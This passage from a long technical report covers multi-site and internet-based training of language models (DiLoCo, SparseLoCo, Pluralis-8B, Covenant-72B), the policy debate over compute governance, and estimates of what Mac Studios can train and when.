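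With *g* = 2.5, that is about 13 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer hardware. The same reasoning applies to a 530-year run on four Macs, even if Apple's chips improve much more slowly than AI clusters do. If the chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the best duration would be about three years.

### Runs across several sites

If one site can't get enough power, a company can divide a training run among several. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacenter buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI also used several supercomputers for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Training across separate campuses is still uncommon, and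 according to Epoch AI's site data, companies have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

These runs use data parallelism between sites, so the sites exchange gradients only once per step. Inside each site, the chips still split the model by layers, matrices or experts and communicate over fast local links.

Most other arrangements would be too slow over long distances. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 10 milliseconds. That delay barely matters if the sites exchange gradients once per step. But tensor parallelism for a model with DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers needs 244 exchanges for each microbatch, which at 10 milliseconds each would add 2.4 seconds of delay.

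Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a very large run of this kind, using a hypothetical network of 23 datacenters beside gas power plants in the eastern United States, with 10 GW of power in total and 4,800 kilometres of fibre between them. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, each step could take just under five seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites would have to exchange their gradients in a quarter of a second.

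Signals would take about 24 milliseconds to travel through the network. Sending the gradients in 16-bit form would take another 0.19 seconds at six petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters, excluding chips.

The batch size is the weakest assumption, because it extrapolates from much smaller experiments. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 360 million tokens for this much data. At that size, each step would have to finish in about 1.5 seconds, and the links would need nearly four times the bandwidth to keep the delay below 5%. That would use all the network capacity of the servers at the smallest site. Sending gradients during the backward pass, as Huang and colleagues did with their Macs, would ease the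 problem.

Splitting a training run across several sites also adds network links that can fail, complicates checkpoints and requires permits from several states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can power, and to spread runs across several only when they have no better option. The main advantage of using several sites is access to electricity. In the United States, a request to connect a site of 200 MW or more to the grid can take over four and a half years, while many power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare.

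Each site in such a run is a large cluster with a fast internal network, and the companies lay dedicated fibre between sites. An ordinary business internet connection is far slower. Epoch AI calculates that such a connection, at 10 Gb/s with a 100-millisecond delay, could send a model's gradients in under a second only if the model had at most 560 million parameters.

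## Training over slow links and the internet

A home connection is slower still. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), less than a hundredth of that business connection's speed. In ordinary data parallelism, each computer sends about twice the size of the gradient at every step. If DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters have 32-bit gradients, one exchange takes

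2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or just over eight days. The run has 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. That is ten times as long as four Macs would need for the arithmetic. Recruiting more computers wouldn't help, because each one would still have to send the same amount of data.

Developers have trained models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet by having their computers exchange data less often and send far less each time.

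### Many steps, then one exchange

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every participant, which can be one computer or a whole server, starts with the same weights *θ* and trains for *H* steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, without contacting the others. Because each participant trains on different text, their weights drift apart.

After *H* steps, participant *r* has weights *θ*ᵣ and works out how far they have moved:

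Δᵣ = *θ* − *θ*ᵣ

The participants average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights:

*θ* ← *θ* − *α* × (average of all Δᵣ)

If the step size *α* is 1, the new weights are the average of all the workers' weights. DiLoCo also adds part of the previous update to each new one, which makes the updates smoother. Every worker then starts the next *H* steps from the new *θ*.

According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could run up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,300 years for DeepSeek-V3 to about 11.

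The penalty grows with the number of participants. In later tests, going from one participant to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the penalty by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a datacenter to reach the same quality. For 7,800 Macs training separately, the factor would be 5.7, and a 100-day run would take over a year and a half. These estimates extrapolate far beyond eight participants, and the true penalty could be much higher or lower.

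In the original DiLoCo, the chips are idle during an exchange. Participants training INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's ten-billion-parameter model, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes synchronising. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this wait by dividing the weights into groups and exchanging one group at a time while training continues. For INTELLECT-1, running the exchanges entirely during training would have saved almost a fifth of the total time. Epoch AI expects such methods to reduce model quality only modestly, but as of December 2025 many of them hadn't been tested at scale or in combination.

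### Smaller updates

Participants can also use fewer bits for each number they send. INTELLECT-1 exchanged 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones, and Streaming DiLoCo uses 4-bit numbers.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Their method, SparseLoCo, divides each weight matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and sends only the 64 largest of the 4,096 changes in each block. Each change takes two bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer.

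Throwing away 98% of the changes would normally damage training, so each participant stores what it hasn't sent and adds it to the next update. Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 units in every round, and only changes larger than 1 are sent. SparseLoCo reduces the stored amount by 5% each round, so the total grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, when it is sent in the fourth round.

Each participant in the Covenant-72B run trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The GPUs were therefore training for 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. Lidin and colleagues give these figures for connections of at most 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. However, each update works out at about 2 GB, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s, so the real connections may have been faster.

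SparseLoCo requires every participant to download the updates of all the others, which limits how many can take part. This is manageable with 20 participants, but with 7,800, each would have to download about 15 TB per round, which would take almost three days at 500 Mb/s.

### A model split among many computers

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 GB can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. A Mac Studio with 512 GB could hold one of up to 32 billion, so this kind of training would make better use of the Mac's memory than a warehouse cluster would.

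Pluralis Research, an Australian company, instead divides the model into a pipeline, so that each computer holds only a few layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model trained with it. Pluralis-8B represents each token by 5,120 numbers, so in 32-bit form the activations for a 4,096-token passage come to 671 megabits, which take over three seconds to send at 200 Mb/s.

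Pluralis reduces this 100-fold by restricting what the layers can output. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers for each token. Pluralis builds the matrices that produce these outputs as a product *ZU*ᵀ, where *U* is the same for every layer and has only about 51 columns. About 51 numbers per token then fully describe whatever the layers add. The computers send those numbers, and the receiver uses *U* to reconstruct all 5,120. The compression is lossless, but the layers are less flexible than in a standard model.

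Several computers hold the same layers, and their weights must stay similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange, and a computer may take several steps before the average arrives. The software therefore takes the difference between the average and the weights the computer sent, and adds it to the computer's current weights. Replacing the current weights with the average would erase those steps.

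Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis used this system to train a model on 500 billion tokens. Computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. A computer working on the middle layers, which outside contributors helped to train, typically spent 276 milliseconds calculating and 139 waiting for data. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

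The final loss was slightly higher than in a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Pluralis used the same compressed design for both runs, so the difference shows only the effect of slow connections and unreliable computers. A standard model might have reached a lower loss than either.

### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after pretraining, is easier to spread over the internet. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The computers that generate answers perform only forward passes and send back text, which is very little data. They need new weights from time to time, but their copy can usually be two to five training steps out of date.

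Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 computers contributed, and generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training. Macs would suit generating answers because it depends mainly on memory speed. But each new set of weights would be about 64 GB, which takes 43 minutes to download at 200 Mb/s.

The effect on model quality is unclear. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and notes that the cause could be a general problem with this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. This method also can't replace pretraining, because it needs a model that already writes reasonable answers.

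### The models trained so far

The table shows the main pretraining runs over the internet. Training compute comes from the six-operations rule, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured it.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | not listed |
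| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | mostly gaming and workstation cards |

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used datacenter GPUs in scattered places. Covenant-72B's participants were anonymous, but they used servers with eight B200s, which few people keep at home. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) is therefore probably wrong to describe them as using home internet connections. Nous Research, the company that organised Consilience 40B, doesn't say in its announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, what hardware the participants used.

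Only Pluralis-8B clearly relied on consumer hardware, though not exclusively. Each of the 330 outside computers had to have one of a few NVIDIA card models, and 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, the top gaming cards of their generations. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a datacenter card. By late June, gaming cards made up only about 40% of the connected cards. The median computer also had 504 GB of system memory, far more than a gaming PC has, which suggests that many of the computers were hosted servers.

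Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages of the model on 24 machines, which supplied 30% of the pooled computing power. It ran 20 more machines in the middle stages. If all 44 were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

The models' test scores give some idea of how much this kind of training reduces quality. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on a single cluster with about 15% more compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and K2 scored 65.5. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and K2 scored 82.9. The models' training text differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links, but any loss of quality can't have been very large.

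Consilience 40B did much worse, scoring 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. It scored below Llama 2 7B on every test in the comparison, although Meta trained that model with less than a third as much compute. Consilience used DeMo, an optimizer that sends large changes first and saves up the small ones. The poor result could be due to DeMo, the training text or other choices.

None of these models was close to the best of its time. Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that people would have liked Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

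### Macs at home

The hardware requirements for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B ruled out Macs. EXO, the company that compared a Mac Studio with NVIDIA's DGX Spark, has worked on methods that could suit Macs. Its researchers developed SPARTA, the sparse averaging method that Pluralis adapted, and Kryś and colleagues list an EXO tool among programs for simulating distributed training. The largest Mac training cluster with detailed results is still the one at Skywalker Sound, which used a local network.

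In theory, Pluralis's methods would let Macs at home train a much larger model. Suppose the 7,800 Macs for DeepSeek-V3 are in people's homes instead of a warehouse. They are still arranged in 128 pipelines with one layer per Mac, so each Mac still does 37 seconds of arithmetic on 120 passages per step.

Without compression, each Mac would also have to upload 59 MB of activations and 59 MB of gradients for every passage. At 60 Mb/s, this would take 31 minutes per step. Compressing both 100-fold would reduce this to 19 seconds. Averaging 5% of the weights every 20 steps would add about 31 seconds per step. The uploads would then take about 50 seconds per step, or four and a half months for the whole run. The Macs could do most of the arithmetic during the uploads.

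No one has tried anything close to this. Pluralis had about 16 computers for each stage of its model, while the Mac setup would need 128 for each layer. The last stage was slowing down the rest, but Pluralis chose not to add more computers to it because the weights might have drifted too far apart. Pluralis also tested its compression on a model without experts. Each Mac would need room for 184 GB of training state, more than the standard 96 GB of memory. Still, the estimate suggests that bandwidth might not be the main obstacle. It could be harder to find 7,800 suitable Macs whose owners will keep them running for months.

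Even Pluralis-8B would be a long project for a few machines. Four M5 Ultras at 40% utilisation would need five years for its arithmetic.

### Whether internet training can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier model over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that no one was likely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. The largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

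Epoch AI doubted that they would, and looked at two earlier networks to judge how much computing power people might contribute. The first was Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the estimate for training GPT-4.

This total is generous because it counts every operation as useful training. Pluralis's computers reached 24% utilisation, and at that level the total would be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about one and a half times DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Newer graphics cards would raise the figure. But a Folding@home computer can work on its own simulation for hours, so the project never had to solve the communication problem.

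Bitcoin, the second comparison, pays its participants. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI datacenter that could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run. The mining chips can't train models because they can only do Bitcoin's calculations, but the comparison shows how much people will invest when they expect to profit. An AI network would have to offer similar rewards to attract that much investment.

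Long (2024), who leads Pluralis, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that there is no fundamental technical barrier to decentralized training. Home computers need no separate cooling system and can use cheap surplus electricity, and it matters little if each one is often idle, as long as the whole network is fast. Most importantly, in Long's view, the best model wins most of the market, so an open network that gathers more computing power than any company could succeed even if its training costs more. Long points out that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 GW in 2022, far more than any company's AI chips.

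The potential for AI training over the internet looks much larger when judged by Bitcoin's electricity use than by the cost of its equipment. OpenAI's site in Abilene uses 0.8 GW and cost about as much as all of Bitcoin's equipment, so an AI network that used as much power as Bitcoin would cost around 20 times that amount.

Long also cites a Mac chip, the M3 Max, to argue that consumer hardware is competitive. It has up to 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, and uses about 100 watts at its peak, compared with 700 for the H100. But Long's comparison omits arithmetic speed. The M3 Max has half the GPU cores of an M3 Ultra, so it peaks at about 14 TFLOP/s, while the H100 reaches 989 with 16-bit numbers. The H100 does about ten times as much arithmetic per watt.

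The results from 2026 support Long on the technical question: two years after the article, Pluralis trained a model with billions of parameters on scattered computers, with a tolerable loss of efficiency. The results also support Epoch AI on scale, because the computers in that run had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 40 H100s, or 330 M5 Ultras.

Pluralis had more applicants than places. It admitted about 60 outside computers at a time and turned away two-thirds of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address. Even so, 612 is very small compared with the 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home had at its peak. Covenant-72B had too few contributors. It averaged 16.9 per round, below its maximum of 20, and the team had to extend the training schedule.

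Growth has also slowed. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest run of its kind in March 2026, used about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience 40B. Twenty-fold growth would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the estimate for the largest frontier run has doubled with GPT-6 Astra, to about 2,000 times Covenant-72B's compute.

A larger attempt may have stalled. According to BlockEden, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left the Bittensor network in April 2026, saying that one of the network's co-founders really controlled it. Other members restarted the project and announced a trillion-parameter run for May, but no finished model seems to have appeared. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and timings imply a speed of about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with all 20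 groups, at which the larger run would take well over two years.

Open projects can also get computing power through donations. In August 2026, the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, on 11 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's compute. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife donated the computing time. If the run went to plan, the donated time on these 792 GPUs provided more compute than any known pretraining run over the internet has used.

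### Rules that depend on finding large datacenters

Governments can regulate powerful models partly because training them takes many chips concentrated in a few places. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such rules are easier to enforce if anyone training above the threshold needs a datacenter that is too large to hide.

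Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication methods could weaken this assumption in two ways. A company could use "distributed" training, in which one organisation trains across several sites, to split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees how large it is. In "decentralised" training, independent people contribute computers and no one is in charge, so there might be no one whom a government could order to stop. They add that no network was fully decentralised when they wrote. Pluralis-8B does not seem to have been fully decentralised either, since Pluralis decided who could join and ran the first and last stages itself.

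They don't think computing power has become less important. These methods change where the chips can be, but not how many a run needs, so export controls on chips would still work. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that proves useful.

Before Kryś and colleagues published their paper, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called such fears overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters for a frontier run, even one spread over many sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud providers know which customers rent large numbers of chips and could share that information. The article adds that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, since it needs less communication.

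Rahman (2026) is more worried. Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggest that runs above most legal thresholds could be feasible over ordinary internet connections, even if each group of chips were too small for regulators to track. This doesn't necessarily contradict Heim and Pilz, who were discussing the frontier. The frontier moves up every year, while a legal threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As chips get faster and methods improve, a run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs fewer machines.

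So far, real runs are well below that threshold. Covenant-72B was trained publicly on datacenter chips and used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP. A secret run also couldn't rely on open recruitment, as Covenant and Pluralis did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless suggests that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It also cites the sceptic Mueller, who considers AI computing just another form of distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

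*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several possible responses. Regulators could lower the size at which owners must report a cluster, limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lower limits would mean inspecting many more owners. A limit on memory would affect Mac Studios much sooner than a limit on computing power, because they have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

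## What a few Macs can train today, and how soon they could do more

Most people who own a Mac Studio don't need a frontier model, and one Mac can finish many smaller training jobs in hours or days. At 40% utilisation, an M5 Ultra performs about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day and four perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Dividing the total FLOP a job requires by these figures gives its rough duration in days.

| Job | Operations (FLOP) | One M5 Ultra | Four M5 Ultras |
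|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 hours | 26 minutes |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 9 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 hours | 31 minutes |
| Smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 10 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 42 hours | 11 hours |
| GPT-2-level model, 2026 methods | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10 days | 2.6 days |
| 9 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 6.3 years | 19 months |
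| GPT-3, as trained in 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 200 years | 51 years |

The nine-billion-parameter model in the fifth row is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that produces the best model for a given amount of compute.

The GPT-2-level figure comes from nanochat, a small open-source program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a chatbot from scratch. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how quickly a server with eight H100s can train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a set of 22 tests. The first entry, from January 2026, took 3.04 hours and 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute needed to train a model of GPT-2's size on 30 billion tokens.

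By March, the record was down to 1.80 hours. Better training text saved the most time, and AI agents that ran their own experiments on a smaller model found the last improvements. Switching to 8-bit numbers saved only 4%, so a Mac could benefit from most of this progress. The March version uses about a quarter fewer tokens than January's, so one M5 Ultra might finish in a little over a week. Results also vary by chance. In seven identical runs of a slightly earlier version, three models scored below GPT-2.

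The last column assumes that four Macs are four times as fast as one. In a test by Geerling, four M3 Ultras solved a large set of equations only 2.8 times as fast as one, but they used slow Ethernet, and two had half as much memory as the others. The GPT-2-level run should scale better because it processes half a million tokens per step. At the Thunderbolt speeds that Huang and colleagues measured, exchanging gradients would add less than 10% to the time.

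### What people have trained on Macs

No one seems to have published training times for a language model on an M5 Ultra, but people have measured training speeds on smaller Macs. In *Llm.🔥*, the programmer ulmentflam reports training the smallest GPT-2 at 8,210 tokens per second on an M4 Max, using GPU code written for the purpose. At that speed, ten billion tokens would take 14 days. PyTorch ran at about 4,800 tokens per second on the same chip, and ulmentflam's code ran at about 30,000 on NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop. In *scaling gpt2*, jjschwartz reached three million tokens per second on eight H100s, fast enough to train on ten billion tokens in under an hour.

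The M4 Max ran at about 6 TFLOP/s, while the table is based on an assumed 49 TFLOP/s for an M5 Ultra. The newer chip has twice as many GPU cores, each with a matrix unit, so that speed is plausible for large matrices. Small models often leave part of a chip idle, so the times in the first few rows are optimistic.

Even a basic Mac can train a very small model that works, if the subject is narrow enough. In *Training a TinyStories-Style GPT Model from Scratch*, sergioperezcheco describes training a 44-million-parameter model on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. After nine and a quarter hours, the model could write in the style of the short, simple children's stories in its training data.

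General text is much harder. In *nanochat-mlx d4*, tjdoomer trained a 37-million-parameter model on an M4 Max, for a few minutes on web text and about three hours on conversations. Its sample output starts "The capital of France is" and then repeats "the". About 92% of its parameters are in tables with an entry for each token in the vocabulary, which leaves only three million for the layers that process the text.

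The blogger Sean Goedecke looked for the best model that a MacBook Pro could train in five minutes. A billion-parameter model would process only a few thousand tokens in that time. A model with 10,000 parameters could train on far more text, but it stopped improving after 30 seconds and wrote gibberish. Longer runs involve the same trade-off between model size and the amount of training text.

Some published training times are much too short. scasella's *nanochat-mlx*, a version of nanochat for Macs, lists about 24 hours to reproduce GPT-2 on an M3 Pro. That chip has at most 18 GPU cores, compared with 80 in the M3 Ultra, so its peak is about 6.4 TFLOP/s. Even at that speed, it would need 78 days to perform the operations in nanochat's January run. tjdoomer found that the program's smallest setting stops after 50 steps by default, so the listed times may be for shortened runs.

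The choice of software can matter as much as the chip. Carlsmith's *How much faster does a small GPT train on an Apple Silicon* measures how fast a small model learns addition on an M1 Max. Replacing a MATLAB program with PyTorch made training 3.7 times as fast, and moving from the main processor to the GPU then doubled the speed. vglazer's *Training On Metal* reports that a PyTorch feature intended to speed up training slowed it down on a MacBook, and recommends MLX or tinygrad for training from scratch.

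### Jobs that suit a Mac

Fine-tuning with adapters such as LoRA suits Macs best, because it needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. Macs also have an advantage when the training texts are long, because longer texts need more memory. arahim3 measured about 18 GB of memory use when fine-tuning a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters on 4,096-token texts, which is most of the memory on a 24 GB gaming card. Huang and colleagues used Macs with 512 GB to fine-tune a model 15 times that size on texts four times as long.

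A Mac is also useful when the training data has to stay in the building. A hospital may not be allowed to upload patient records to a rented server, but it could fine-tune an open model on a Mac overnight.

Carlsmith's addition model works well for teaching because students can easily check whether it has learned to add. They can then change the model and train it again on an ordinary laptop. The examples have to be small, though. One reader's MacBook with 16 GB of memory froze when running Carlsmith's tests.

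Researchers can use a Mac to find mistakes before they pay for faster hardware. *Local training*, a guide to an OpenAI contest for small models, suggests testing ideas on a Mac and then moving to cloud GPUs.

Experiments with small models can still require a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small GPT-2-style model. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent had cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The experiments took around 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. One M5 Ultra would need about 13 years to do the same work.

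### Buying a Mac, buying a graphics card or renting

A student who wants to train the GPT-2-level model could rent eight H100s. Karpathy's January run cost about $73 this way, at $3 per GPU per hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). The student could instead use an M5 Ultra or a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, which performs about 165 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The table assumes 40% utilisation for the M5 Ultra and the RTX 4090, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

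| Option | Purchase price | Time | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rented H100s | none | 3 hours | $73 |
| One RTX 4090 | $1,599 at launch, plus a PC | 8 days | about $15 |
| One M5 Ultra with 96 GB | $6,800 | 10 days | $10–18 |

The Mac saves at most $63 per run compared with renting. It would have to train more than 100 such models to pay for itself, which would take at least three years of continuous work. A Mac with 512 GB of memory would need at least ten years. For someone who already owns the Mac or needs it for other work, the only extra cost is electricity.

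The gaming card is slightly faster than the Mac and much cheaper, even though its current price is well above the launch price Feng and colleagues list. But the training state of the largest GPT-2 would fill all 24 GB of the card's memory, so the student would need one of the methods that save memory or move data elsewhere. Electricity hardly affects the choice, since in Feng and colleagues' tests an M2 Ultra's GPU used 115 joules per training step and an RTX 4090 used 109.

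More expensive cards have the same problem. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *Silicon Showdown*, note that the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory, and that a model too large for a card's memory can lose over 90% of its speed. Better offloading software reduces this penalty in training, but a buyer who wants to fine-tune models of 30 billion parameters or more still has a good reason to consider a Mac. For smaller models, an NVIDIA machine is usually faster. Raschka, in *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, trained a 355-million-parameter model much faster on the DGX Spark than on a Mac mini.

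A model can fit in a Mac's memory and still be impractical to train on it. The nine-billion-parameter model in the first table needs 144 GB of training state, which fits easily on a Mac with 512 GB, but training it there would take over six years. Renting H100s at $3 an hour each to do the same arithmetic would cost about $20,500, less than the Mac's price of $22,299, and 64 of them would finish in under five days.

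The owner can usually spot such a plan by training for a few minutes, measuring the tokens per second and dividing the total number of training tokens by that speed to estimate how long the run would take. Another bad sign is a plan that relies on a speed measured while a Mac was generating text, or that starts from random weights when someone could fine-tune a free model instead.

### When four Macs could do a frontier run

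Four M5 Ultras at 40% utilisation perform about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 81,000 times as large. But Apple's chips are getting faster, and better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given result.

Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 9.8 times the peak AI compute of the M1 Ultra, which came out about four and a half years earlier. That is growth of 1.67 times a year. If better methods also divide the necessary compute by *a* each year, four new Macs could match the run within a year of training after

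ln(81,000)/(ln 1.67 + ln *a*) years

Without any improvement in methods, this gives 22 years. With a threefold improvement each year, it gives seven.

The rate of improvement for Apple's chips is probably too high. Apple reports the same 9.8-fold gain for processing prompts, so the figure may reflect the gain on that task more than the gain in peak speed. Carlsmith gives a peak of about 10 TFLOP/s for the M1 Max, and the M1 Ultra joins two of those chips, for a peak of about 20 TFLOP/s. The M5 Ultra's estimated 122 TFLOP/s is only about six times that, and at this slower rate of improvement the estimate rises from 22 years to 28.

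The M5 Ultra also added matrix units, which Apple can do only once. Dividing Apple's 9.8-fold gain since the M1 Ultra by the 4.3-fold gain since the M3 Ultra gives a 2.3-fold gain over the three years between the M1 and M3 versions, or 1.32-fold a year. The next table compares the two rates.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips improve 1.67 times a year | Chips improve 1.32 times a year |
|---|---|---|
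| None | 22 years | 41 years |
| 1.6 times | 12 years | 15 years |
| 2.2 times | 9 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | 7 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 4 years | 4 years |

The projection depends mainly on how fast methods improve, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Once methods improve quickly, the speed of Apple's chips makes little difference.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared published models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold a year, but based this on the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites both estimates alongside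 a guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates, so the three figures don't necessarily confirm one another.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. This includes gains from better data and the training that follows pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year, depending on how it combines the results. Epoch AI warns that trends of this kind are often based on a handful of models, and that some imply absurd improvements of 30,000 times a year.

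Part of the progress may come from training on text that a larger model has written. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned to imitate BERT and kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Four Macs could train a model this way, but only after someone with a datacenter had trained the larger one.

Estimates for small models are lower. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The winning time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026. Progress had been slower before then, so Gundlach measured the whole period since GPT-2's release in 2019 and found an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 times with better data. Nearly all of the recent gains came from doing fewer operations, so they could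 help Macs too.

nanochat gives a similar result for a larger model. If OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, it used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 21 times as much as nanochat's January run, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. Karpathy's statement that the cost of training GPT-2 falls 2.5-fold a year is consistent with this, because the cost also reflects cheaper chips.

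The assumed rate of improvement in training methods already matters for a model as good as GPT-3. Four M5 Ultras could train one in under a month if methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, but would take about three years if the rate has been 1.6 times a year.

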